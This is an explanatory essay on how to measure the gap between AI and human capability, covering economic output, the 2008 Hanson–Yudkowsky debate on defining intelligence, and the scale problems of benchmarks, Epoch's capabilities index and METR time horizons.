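# Measuring the Capability Gap Between AI and Humans by Economic Output

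## The quantities being compared

Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes express the gap between AI and humans as a multiple, saying that a system is ten times as capable as a person or will one day be a thousand times as capable. Such claims need a unit of measurement, which the word "capable" does not supply. One group of measures uses economic output, comparing what an AI system can produce with what a person or a whole population can produce, and stating the result in dollars a year or in numbers of workers.

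The multiples run from fractions into the billions, so these writers count in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold gap is three orders and a twofold gap is about 0.3. Orders add when factors are multiplied, which makes it easy to break a large claim into parts. For example, the essay *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies account for six orders of magnitude, and the speed adds one or two more. The "country" would therefore do seven or eight orders of magnitude more work than one person in the same time. This figure leaves out the quality of the work, which the word "geniuses" describes but doesn't quantify.

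Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of what an economy produces. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* defines it as the value added by all producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Value added is what a producer sells less what it buys from other producers, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts only once. Real output is the same total with price changes removed, which matters when comparing years. World GDP in current dollars rose by 6% between 2024 and 2025, but that figure combines extra output with higher prices and changes in exchange rates. Our World in Data uses a series in constant international dollars, which corrects for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries.

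Output per worker is output divided by the number of people at work. It depends on workers' tools and circumstances as well as their ability. Economists model this with a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs such as labour, machines and computing power. A clerk with a spreadsheet produces more than an equally able clerk with a paper ledger. An AI system's output likewise depends on the files it can open and the actions its owner allows it to take.

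### Three gaps

Claims about AI and human output tend to conflate three comparisons. The gap per copy compares the output of one running copy of an AI system with that of one worker. The gap per dollar compares the output from a dollar spent on AI with the output from a dollar of wages. The gap in total compares the output of all AI systems with that of all human workers.

A comparison between AI and human workers can give very different results depending on whether output is measured per copy, per dollar or in total. In an invented example, an insurer employs 1,000 claims clerks, who each settle 40 claims a day and cost $200 a day. It also rents enough chips to run 200 copies of an AI system, each of which settles 20 claims a day to the same standard and costs $10 a day. Each copy settles half as many claims as a clerk, but the AI settles ten times as many per dollar (2 against 0.2). In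 total, the AI settles a tenth as many claims as the clerks (4,000 a day against 40,000). If the insurer rents a hundred times as many chips, the AI's total rises to 400,000 claims a day, ten times the clerks' total, though each copy is no better at the job. Someone could therefore use correct figures to call this system either ten times as capable as a clerk or half as capable.

Suppose further that one claim in ten requires a visit to a flooded house, which no copy can make. For those claims the ratio per copy is zero, which cannot be shown on a scale of powers of ten, and adding chips does not help. Comparisons by output therefore work only for jobs that both sides can do. This restriction applies to real systems. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, pointed to many tasks that people can do and AI systems cannot, however much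 computing power the systems use.

Recent tests still find that a single copy of an AI does worse than a human on whole pieces of work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional. The best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The rise is steep, but these figures are shares of projects, not ratios of output, so they don't measure how many orders of magnitude AI is behind. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. According to Epoch's *Our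 latest work*, none met the institute's standard for an employee.

The comparison can reverse when it is made per dollar. Epoch AI gave the example of a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay. OpenAI's GPT-5, where it could do the job, would have cost $1 to $10, making it 5 to 100 times cheaper, or 0.7 to 2 orders of magnitude. This estimate includes the price of the text the model generates but not the cost of having a person check the result, so AI's true advantage is probably smaller. The estimate also dates quickly. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, in a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that pace, and with wages steady, the gap per dollar shifts in AI's favor by more than one order of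 magnitude a year on tasks that AI can already do, even if models don't become more capable.

Some writers prefer to reason about brain emulations, whose skill is not in question. A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as the original person would. If the insurer emulated one of its clerks and ran the emulation at ordinary human speed and hours, both would handle 40 claims a day, so the gap per copy would be zero by definition. An economy staffed by such emulations could gain an advantage only from cheaper or faster running, longer hours, or more copies. Running the emulated clerk ten times as fast would give 400 claims a day, provided that the letters it waits for also arrived ten times as fast. The gap per copy would then be one order of magnitude, with no change in the clerk's skill.

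### A ruler from one worker to the world

Measuring the gap in total requires a scale that runs from a single worker to the world economy, and both ends can be estimated from published figures. The World Bank puts world GDP in 2025 at $118.35 trillion, or about 10^14 dollars. UN News (2026), reporting the annual survey of the International Labour Organization (ILO), gives a projected unemployment rate of 4.9% for 2026, or 186 million people. Those two numbers imply a world labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion are employed. Dividing GDP by the number of employed people gives roughly $33,000 a year for the average worker, or 10^4.5 dollars. The GDP figure is for 2025 and the employment figure is for 2026, but the difference is too small to matter on a scale marked in factors of ten.

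| Producer | Output in a year | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One average worker | $33,000 | 4.5 |
| A firm with 2.1 million average workers | $69 billion | 10.8 |
| The United States | $30.6 trillion | 13.5 |
| The world | $118 trillion | 14.1 |

The firm in the table is partly made up. It has 2.1 million workers, Epoch AI's figure for the world's largest employer, but the table assigns each of them the world's average output. A real firm of that size would have sales much larger than this output figure, because sales include the value of everything the firm bought from its suppliers. The American figure comes from Korzhumbayev's *A $117 Trillion World Economy in One Picture*, a news article based on data from *The Economist*. The article's world total is about 1% below the World Bank's, a difference too small to show on the ruler.

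The output of the world economy is about 9.5 orders of magnitude larger than that of the average worker. This gap is just the number of workers, 3.6 billion, because the average worker's output is world output divided by that number. It doesn't mean that humanity is 3.6 billion times as intelligent as the average worker.

The step from one worker to the United States is slightly different because Americans produce more than the world average. American GDP equals the output of about 930 million average workers, but the country has only 342 million people. Each American, children included, therefore accounts for 2.7 times the output of the world's average worker, and the multiple would be higher per American worker. Some of the excess reflects better machines and better-run firms, and some reflects only higher American prices, because the comparison converts currencies at market exchange rates.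 The factor of 2.7 is less than half an order of magnitude, and headcount accounts for the rest of the nine orders between one worker and the United States. Someone who puts a future machine civilization nine orders of magnitude above a single human may therefore be describing little more than its population.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the supply of the specialized memory that limits chip production to estimate how many AI agents the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run. With today's most capable models, those chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents, where an agent is one continuously running session. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, a little over four times a forty-hour week, so together they would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is 0.7 to 1.4 orders of magnitude below the 3.6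 billion people at work.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and supply the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, more than twice the number of people who have jobs. The choice of model therefore determines whether agents or humans supply more hours in total, and the model that puts agents ahead is not one of the most capable. Li and Bye count hours and note that the quality of the work varies. To measure the agents' output in dollars, one would have to assume that an agent's hour is worth as much as an average worker's, and tests of whole projects give little support to that assumption so far.

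### Potential and realized output

The agent counts describe potential output, which is what the systems could produce if all of them were put to useful work. Realized output is what they actually produce, which depends on whether employers adopt them, whether the law allows their use, and how prices adjust. The difference can be very large. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), AI systems read medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use one must deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurers' reimbursement codes and state credentialing boards. Such a system may have a large per-copy lead over a radiologist and still add almost nothing to GDP.

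Axios, in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), reported a similar finding from an OpenAI study of workers in jobs open to automation, such as bookkeepers and data-entry keyers. These workers had used AI for three times as many suitable tasks as people in less exposed occupations, but even they left much of what it could in theory do unused. OpenAI sells these tools and has reason to welcome the finding that they need not eliminate jobs, but it has no obvious reason to understate their use. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* uses the term "conversion gap" for differences in how well people, firms and countries turn AI capability into useful work. The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* found in January 2026 that the expected benefits of AI had "yet to materialize in aggregate productivity figures".

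Prices are another reason that potential and realized output differ. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenues continue to grow fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The first estimate applies today's prices to a much larger quantity of machine labour than is sold today. This is generous, because the price of a given level of performance is falling thirteenfold a year. Li and Bye themselves allow that the result could be a glut.

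Forecasts for the whole economy depend heavily on whether they measure potential or realized output. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating every task people can do remotely would, in theory, double the economy in the most conservative scenario and grow it more than tenfold in an optimistic one. In ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron criticize economists' models for focusing on what AI can do now and neglecting how fast it spreads and how much of a job it can eventually reach. Using a framework that tries to include both, they predict a long-run gain of roughly $2 trillion. AI Frontiers collected forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over a decade. On top of ordinary growth of 2% a year, the lowest would leave the economy about 1.2 times its present size after ten years and the highest about 16 times. Even the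 highest is an increase of only 1.2 orders of magnitude, far less than the multiples people attach to AI's capability.

Economists and AI researchers disagree on three points that determine how far any such multiple can be relied on. The first is whether enough ordinary workers, or ordinary AI copies, could match one who is much better. The second is whether more labour yields proportionally more output, which depends on how easily plentiful labour can substitute for whatever stays scarce (economists call this the elasticity of substitution). The third is whether output statistics would capture the difference. According to an August 2026 estimate listed by Epoch AI, official figures already understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States.

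## Intelligence measured as productivity

Ranking AI systems and people by what they produce assumes that output is a guide to ability. In October 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this assumption in posts and comments on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky had proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to reach goals in many different fields using few resources. Hanson objected that economists had a better way to describe this ability. Yudkowsky responded with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), in which he asked how an economist's measure would work and explained his doubts about it.

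### Hanson's production function

Hanson's advice was to write a production function for the system, task by task. Economists usually write one for a firm or a country, but the same form fits a brain or a program:

output = F(inputs, features)

Hanson's version includes features, which are properties of the system itself, such as the algorithm a program runs, as well as inputs such as hours and computing time. The economist changes one input or feature, holds the rest fixed and measures how much output changes, which gives the partial derivative of output with respect to that input or feature. If an AI system settles 20 insurance claims a day, an extra chip might raise that to 24, and a better algorithm on the old chip might raise it to 30. Intelligence would then mean whichever features raise output on many kinds of task.

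Hanson modeled his approach on research into IQ, a feature of human brains whose effect on output has been studied in many jobs. He said that even this effect was hard to measure. Going further would require deciding how to group unlike tasks and unlike inputs, and which features to count as intelligence. Hanson offered a way to set up the question but not yet a measure, and he admitted that he didn't know how to extend the method to arbitrary systems. His later models of an economy run by brain emulations avoid much of this difficulty, since an emulation's skill is already known.

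### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky began with three requirements for a definition of intelligence. It should not be specific to humans. He compared IQ to a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon, which would have been of little use to the Wright brothers. It should be quantitative, just as an aircraft designer has to know how much lift a wing gives and how much more it needs. It should also allow comparisons between minds that want different things, which rules out scoring each mind by the average utility it achieves. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change its preferences, so utility has no true zero and "twice the utility" has no meaning.

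His own measure needs only a ranking of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the recipe. List the N possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and count the number n that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. A random pick would do as well with probability n/N, and the agent's optimization power in bits is

log2(N/n).

An agent that gets its second-best outcome out of eight scores log2(8/2), or 2 bits. One that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. Each additional bit means the result was half as likely, so ten more bits make it about a thousand times less likely. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of counting them.

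The measure meets the requirement about different goals because it scores a bee and a chess program each against its own ranking, but someone has to know that ranking. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), Hanson pointed out that one can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. For example, an observer could say that a lottery machine "wanted" the six numbers it drew. Yudkowsky replied that an observer should credit a system with a preference only when doing so helps to predict what happens next, which rules out the lottery machine. The reply is sound, but it makes the score depend on an inference about the agent's preferences, whereas an employer can count the claims a clerk settles without knowing the clerk's preferences. Yudkowsky also accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal for practical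 methods to approximate.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formal measure with similar aims, called universal intelligence. It sums an agent's expected reward over every computable environment, weighting each by 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. Simple environments therefore count most. But the length of a description depends on the computer that reads it, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of computer. Like prices in GDP, the weights determine how much success in one environment counts relative to success in another.

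### Dividing by resources

A high score in bits doesn't have to come from intelligence. Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then steer the world much further than Einstein could, though nobody would call him smarter. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, had already pointed out in September that if an algorithm isn't penalized for the number of attempts it makes, the best algorithm is usually to try everything.

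Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization power. In the September discussion, a reader had objected that if intelligence meant the ability to shape the world, a man who lost his limbs would become less intelligent. Yudkowsky had answered that this ability was optimization power, and that intelligence was the efficient use of time, computing power, senses and limbs in exercising it. On this account, the man becomes less powerful, but if he still gets his way he must be very intelligent. Yudkowsky also wanted to count resources because natural selection has produced eyes and wings, but took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, some 10^44 experiments, and he didn't want to rank it with human engineers. As a rough measure, he suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

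Hanson answered that this made little sense even if one accepted bits as the unit of output. Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive and showed why with an example of two minds, A and B. A gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and B gets 80 bits from two trillion.

| | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
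| Bits achieved | 40 | 80 |
| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 |
| Random tries needed to do as well | about 10^12 | about 10^24 |
| Bits from guessing on the same budget | 40 | 41 |

Division gives A and B the same score. But a random search would need about 2^40 (10^12) tries to match A and about 2^80 (10^24) to match B. If each guess takes one operation, as the last row of the table assumes, A has done no better than blind guessing, while B has beaten it by 39 bits, or nearly twelve orders of magnitude. Real guesses take more than one operation, which would increase both minds' margins over chance by the same amount, so B's lead over A would not change.

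Dividing total output by total resources amounts to assuming that output rises in proportion to resources, which is false for guessing. If each guess takes one operation, the production function is bits = log2(operations), so doubling the number of operations adds only one bit. A guesser gets about 20 bits from a million operations and about 40 from a trillion. Measured in bits per operation, it would be 500,000 times as intelligent with a million operations as with a trillion, though the guesser is the same. A production function accounts for these diminishing returns because it gives the output at every level of input.

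Yudkowsky objected that a partial derivative also divides a little extra output by a little extra resource, and asked why that was less naive. But a derivative can change along the curve, so the production function shows the guesser's return falling as its budget grows. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out that the example doesn't show how each mind would do on the other's budget. If A would reach 80 bits with two trillion operations, it may be as good as B, but if it would reach only 41, B is far better. If A does better on small budgets and B on large ones, neither is better in general.

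That last case leads to Yudkowsky's main concession, that he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences". A partial ordering ranks only some pairs. One mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, but a mind that excels at chess and one that excels at trading may have no ranking between them. Even when two minds can be ranked, the ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Someone who accepts only a partial ordering can say that a future AI would outperform every human at everything, but not that it would do so by three orders of magnitude. Production functions don't solve this by themselves, since two of them can cross. Getting a single multiple from them requires fixing the budget and deciding how much each task is worth.

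### Can market prices supply the weights?

Economists use prices to value each task, which lets them measure steel, labour, haircuts and software in one unit. Yudkowsky doubted that prices could do the same for intelligence.

Part of his doubt was about information, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, whereas a second truck can carry a second load. Every useful piece of information is therefore unique, and so are many of the inputs used to produce it. He asked how much resource a writer has used, and how well she has done, if she draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts units, since a million copies of an AI system that all write the same report have produced one report. It is a weaker objection to measuring output by price, because different goods can be added together by their prices, as GDP already does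 with films and flour.

Prices can also understate the value of information, since a proof that anyone may read for free earns nothing, however useful it is. Market output therefore includes only part of what a discovery is worth to everyone. Economists have long studied this problem. *Knowledge and Intelligence as Factors of Production* (2007), a reading list, recommends a 1971 article by Jack Hirshleifer on the private and social value of information.

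Yudkowsky next objected that someone has to set the prices. He said that valuing a new drug design at what people will pay for it "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that if the hedge funds are stupid, their valuations will be too. Hanson replied that a market at least helps to group and measure inputs, and that the job is harder without one. As a point about measurement, this seems right. An employer comparing two clerks can take the price of a settled claim as given, but the designer of an AI that must itself decide what is worth making cannot, and Yudkowsky had that designer's position in mind. His objection is also strongest where the producer understands more than the buyers do. A superb drug design will sell for little if no buyer can tell that it is superb. Its price should rise later, when patients recover, so prices are a better guide to the value of goods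 that buyers have tried than of goods they haven't.

Investing is a useful test because investors try to beat the market's own valuation. A reader commenting on *Seq Rerun Intelligence in Economics* proposed that each doubling of an investor's money relative to the market represents one bit of information that the market lacked. The reader estimated that the best investors beat the market by no more than about 25% a year, or a third of a bit. Over 50 years, that rate would yield 16 bits and multiply the money about 70,000 times relative to the market. These bits are closely related to Yudkowsky's, because a gambler who knows nothing and bets at fair odds has at most one chance in 70,000 of multiplying a stake 70,000 times.

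The estimate comes from a forum comment, not a study, but it helps clarify the debate. It puts money and optimization power on one scale, which supports Hanson's position. It also supports Yudkowsky's objection, because the score depends on the other investors. The same person would earn more bits per year in a market of less skilled investors. Luck could also explain the record, since a few out of several hundred thousand gamblers with no knowledge could do as well.

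Yudkowsky thought that prices fail completely on the question "How smart is a human economy?" He drew on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's principle that in a well-organized mind, moving a little computing power from one task to another should bring no gain. Expected utility therefore works as a kind of internal currency. But an observer who sees a mind give up two units of processing for one unit of memory can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using its processors. The same problem applies to an economy. World GDP of $118 trillion is calculated at prices that the world's own buyers and sellers arrived at, and a more capable civilization might value the same steel and labour quite differently.

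Economists can compare two countries at common prices, or one country with its own past. Neither comparison shows whether the prices are wise, so this objection holds. It limits what the larger multiples can mean, because an economy of machines would be a thousand times the size of ours at some set of prices, and someone would have to choose whose prices to use. Yudkowsky's bits have a similar problem, because they require a single ranking of outcomes, and an economy of people who want different things doesn't have one. He acknowledged this in a reply to Hanson the next day and said that inflation-adjusted money values seemed a good proxy.

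Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that all data on the market value of IQ come from humans. "How much would you pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund?" he asked. A study might link ten extra IQ points to a certain increase in pay, but extrapolating far beyond the human range, in either direction, is guesswork. Hanson had said much the same about the limits of his method. However, an employer can avoid this extrapolation by putting a non-human system to work and measuring what it produces. This was rarely practical in 2008, when few machines could do a professional's whole job. The Remote Labor Index now compares AI and human work this way on paid freelance projects. It can't show what a system far beyond today's would earn, and Yudkowsky's objection is still as strong on that question.

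### Ord's two problems

The philosopher Toby Ord tested the rival measure with two puzzles, each solved by a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, while in the second, the string must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first puzzle, all zeros and all ones, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings make a pleasant song, so a song scores lower. But writing a song is much harder than printing 10 million zeros, which takes a few lines of code.

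The digit puzzle's score is equivalent to about three million orders of magnitude of improbability, while the whole world's economic output in dollars is at 14 orders of magnitude. Measuring the same piece of work in bits and in dollars can therefore give very different results. Here the dollar measure is closer to common sense, since people pay for songs and not for strings of zeros. This is partly an accident, because price depends on demand as well as difficulty, and nobody would pay for an unpleasant song even if it took just as much skill to write.

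Yudkowsky replied that the digit puzzle looks easy only because a human sees the solution at once. A mind that had to guess whole strings, and was told only "right" or "wrong" each time, would find it harder than the song. He argued that humans are impressed by how hard it is to find a program that solves the problem, and such a program is trivial to find for the digit puzzle. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how small a target is, but in making it he concedes that bits don't measure how much thought it takes to hit the target.

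Legg had made the general point in a comment a month earlier: a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space slopes towards it. Another commenter applied this to Ord's puzzle. If the judge gives a graded score instead of just a verdict, a solver can fix the digits one at a time, in roughly 10 million steps. The number of solutions and the score in bits are the same under either judge. Only the amount of searching needed changes, which is the kind of difference a production function can represent.

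### Where the argument stopped

Later work on bits ran into a problem similar to the one Yudkowsky found in prices. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that his formula needs a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing. One commenter argued that choosing the right default is "the entire problem", giving the example of getting a taco, which takes little effort in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert. The post also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another by scoring each against the worst possible outcome. That version fails because adding a bad enough outcome, even one with no chance of happening, can push the score as close to zero as one likes. Measuring in bits therefore requires someone to choose a baseline, while the prices needed to measure in dollars can be looked up.

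In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky conceded Hanson's point that simple division was naive, but they did not agree on a unit of output. Hanson hadn't written a production function for a mind in general, and Yudkowsky hadn't calculated the optimization power of any real agent at a real job. That November, they began a longer debate about AI that eventually filled a book. The dispute over economists' concepts continues in Steven Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), which argues that ideas that work well for most purposes mislead people about future AI.

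Yudkowsky moved some way towards Hanson's approach. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) names "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in whether a machine could rapidly improve itself. These returns are how much more ability a system gets by putting computing power and better algorithms into its own improvement. That is a question about a production function whose output is ability, which neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had found a way to measure.

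## The objection that capability has no unit

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to measure intelligence, but both were looking for a measure. A more radical objection is that "ten times more capable" has no meaning, because capability has no unit. Gregory Lewis makes this case in *General capability* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that nobody has a vertical axis for graphs of AI progress on which each step up represents the same amount of improvement, so the graphs can't show how fast AI is improving or how many times better it has become.

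### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Someone who dips a hand into three baths can rank them as cold, warm and hot without knowing how much hotter one is than another. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature. On it, 20°C is 293 and 10°C is 283, so 20°C is 3.5% hotter.

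Saying one AI model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. Saying progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the sizes of two improvements. Saying one model is ten times as capable as another requires a ratio scale, as does stating a capability gap in orders of magnitude. The partial ordering that Yudkowsky was willing to accept is weaker than all of these, since it leaves some pairs of minds unranked.

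Lewis points out that testing an ability involves two inferences, one from the score to whatever the test measures, and another from that to what people care about. Suppose Ann gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and Ben gets 4. Ann is probably better at answering such questions, and probably better at mathematics. But nobody would conclude that she is 50% better at mathematics, although her score is 50% higher. A rough test can still rank people correctly, but it can show how many times better one person is only if the score is almost exactly proportional to what the test measures, and that is almost exactly proportional to what people care about. Sprinting comes close, since a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. But in football, it's hard to say what a player twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would look like.

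### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it completes. Scores have a true zero, but a model that scores zero may still have some of the ability being tested, and one that scores 100% may have room to improve. A curve that flattens as it nears 100% therefore doesn't show that AI progress is slowing.

The choice of tasks also affects the size of each step. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Even the ranking of two systems can be doubtful. Vaintrob describes one system that solves about 40% of the standard problems and 20% of the hardest tier, and another that solves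 60% of the standard problems and 5% of the hardest tier. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to differ in roughly this way when she wrote.

### Winning odds

Games offer something closer to a real unit. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two strengths is the odds that one player beats the other:

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

Strength is on a ratio scale, because a player of strength zero always loses and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. Chess's Elo ratings use the logarithm of strength, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning whether the players are beginners or masters, but a player rated 2,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,000.

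The same method works for tests if we treat each question as an opponent. Ann's odds of answering correctly are 3 to 2 and Ben's are 2 to 3, so her strength is 2.25 times his. Her share of correct answers is 1.5 times his. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much better she is at mathematics.

The same problem affects larger multiples. If one AI model beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1. Lewis argues that this doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming, because the odds depend on both the size of the difference and how reliably the contest detects small ones. In his example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random.

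### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index applies similar mathematics to many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 of them, linking them through models that have taken more than one. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

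Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, illustrate the slope's effect because both have a difficulty of 145.4.

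| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten points of capability add 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other.

The index has no true zero. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. IQ has the same limitation, because its designers chose 100 for the average and 15 points for each standard deviation of skill. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless but that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, which amounts to claiming that the index is an interval scale.

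Lewis disputes this claim because the size of each step comes from the S-shaped logistic curve in the formula. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. If Epoch had assumed a straight line instead, the second gain would be 1.65 times the first. It is hard to tell from scores which is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fit almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868).

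Lewis regards the choice of curve as a minor problem, since any reasonable curve would show the same broad trend. He is more concerned that Epoch has to assume the same curve shape for every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions. Without this assumption, the scores show only how the models rank. Benchmark designers also write new tests to distinguish between current models, so the measure changes along with the models.

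This affects the dispute about whether progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Lewis suggests that the measures may have shifted towards the new models' strengths, because designers began writing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning at about the same time. By his calculation, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. He admits that a real acceleration would also fit these data.

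The claim about impressiveness has had one informal test, and the result did not support it. By the paper's estimates, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many people found the later improvement less impressive. Sparse data on older models could explain the mismatch. So could the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the later change feel gradual.

Putting people on the scale is harder still. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single axis can rank people above those models on puzzles and below them on science. With four axes, models rank above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract reasoning.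 These placements are uncertain, since the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs put the human groups in different places. But the contrast between puzzles and science questions is clear in the raw scores, so any single number for the gap between humans and AI depends on how much weight each skill is given.

### METR's time horizon

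METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes people. It pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. The suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

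Lewis writes the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

where h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs. This is the index's formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. It explains why one graph looks like steady progress and the other like exponential progress: Epoch plots C, while METR reports h, and whenever the logarithm of a quantity rises in a straight line, the quantity itself doubles at regular intervals. According to Epoch, five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, or a factor of 16.

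Lewis next asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this single upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier progress in computing and AI combined. If capability instead grew with the logarithm of the horizon, the upgrade would count as 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

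Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its horizon is uncertain. If the required success rate is 80%, the gain from the upgrade is only 40% of all the gains before it. But the odd result doesn't depend on one model, because a quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in each doubling as in all the previous ones combined. Anyone who thinks a routine upgrade can't outweigh the invention of language models has to reject the linear reading.

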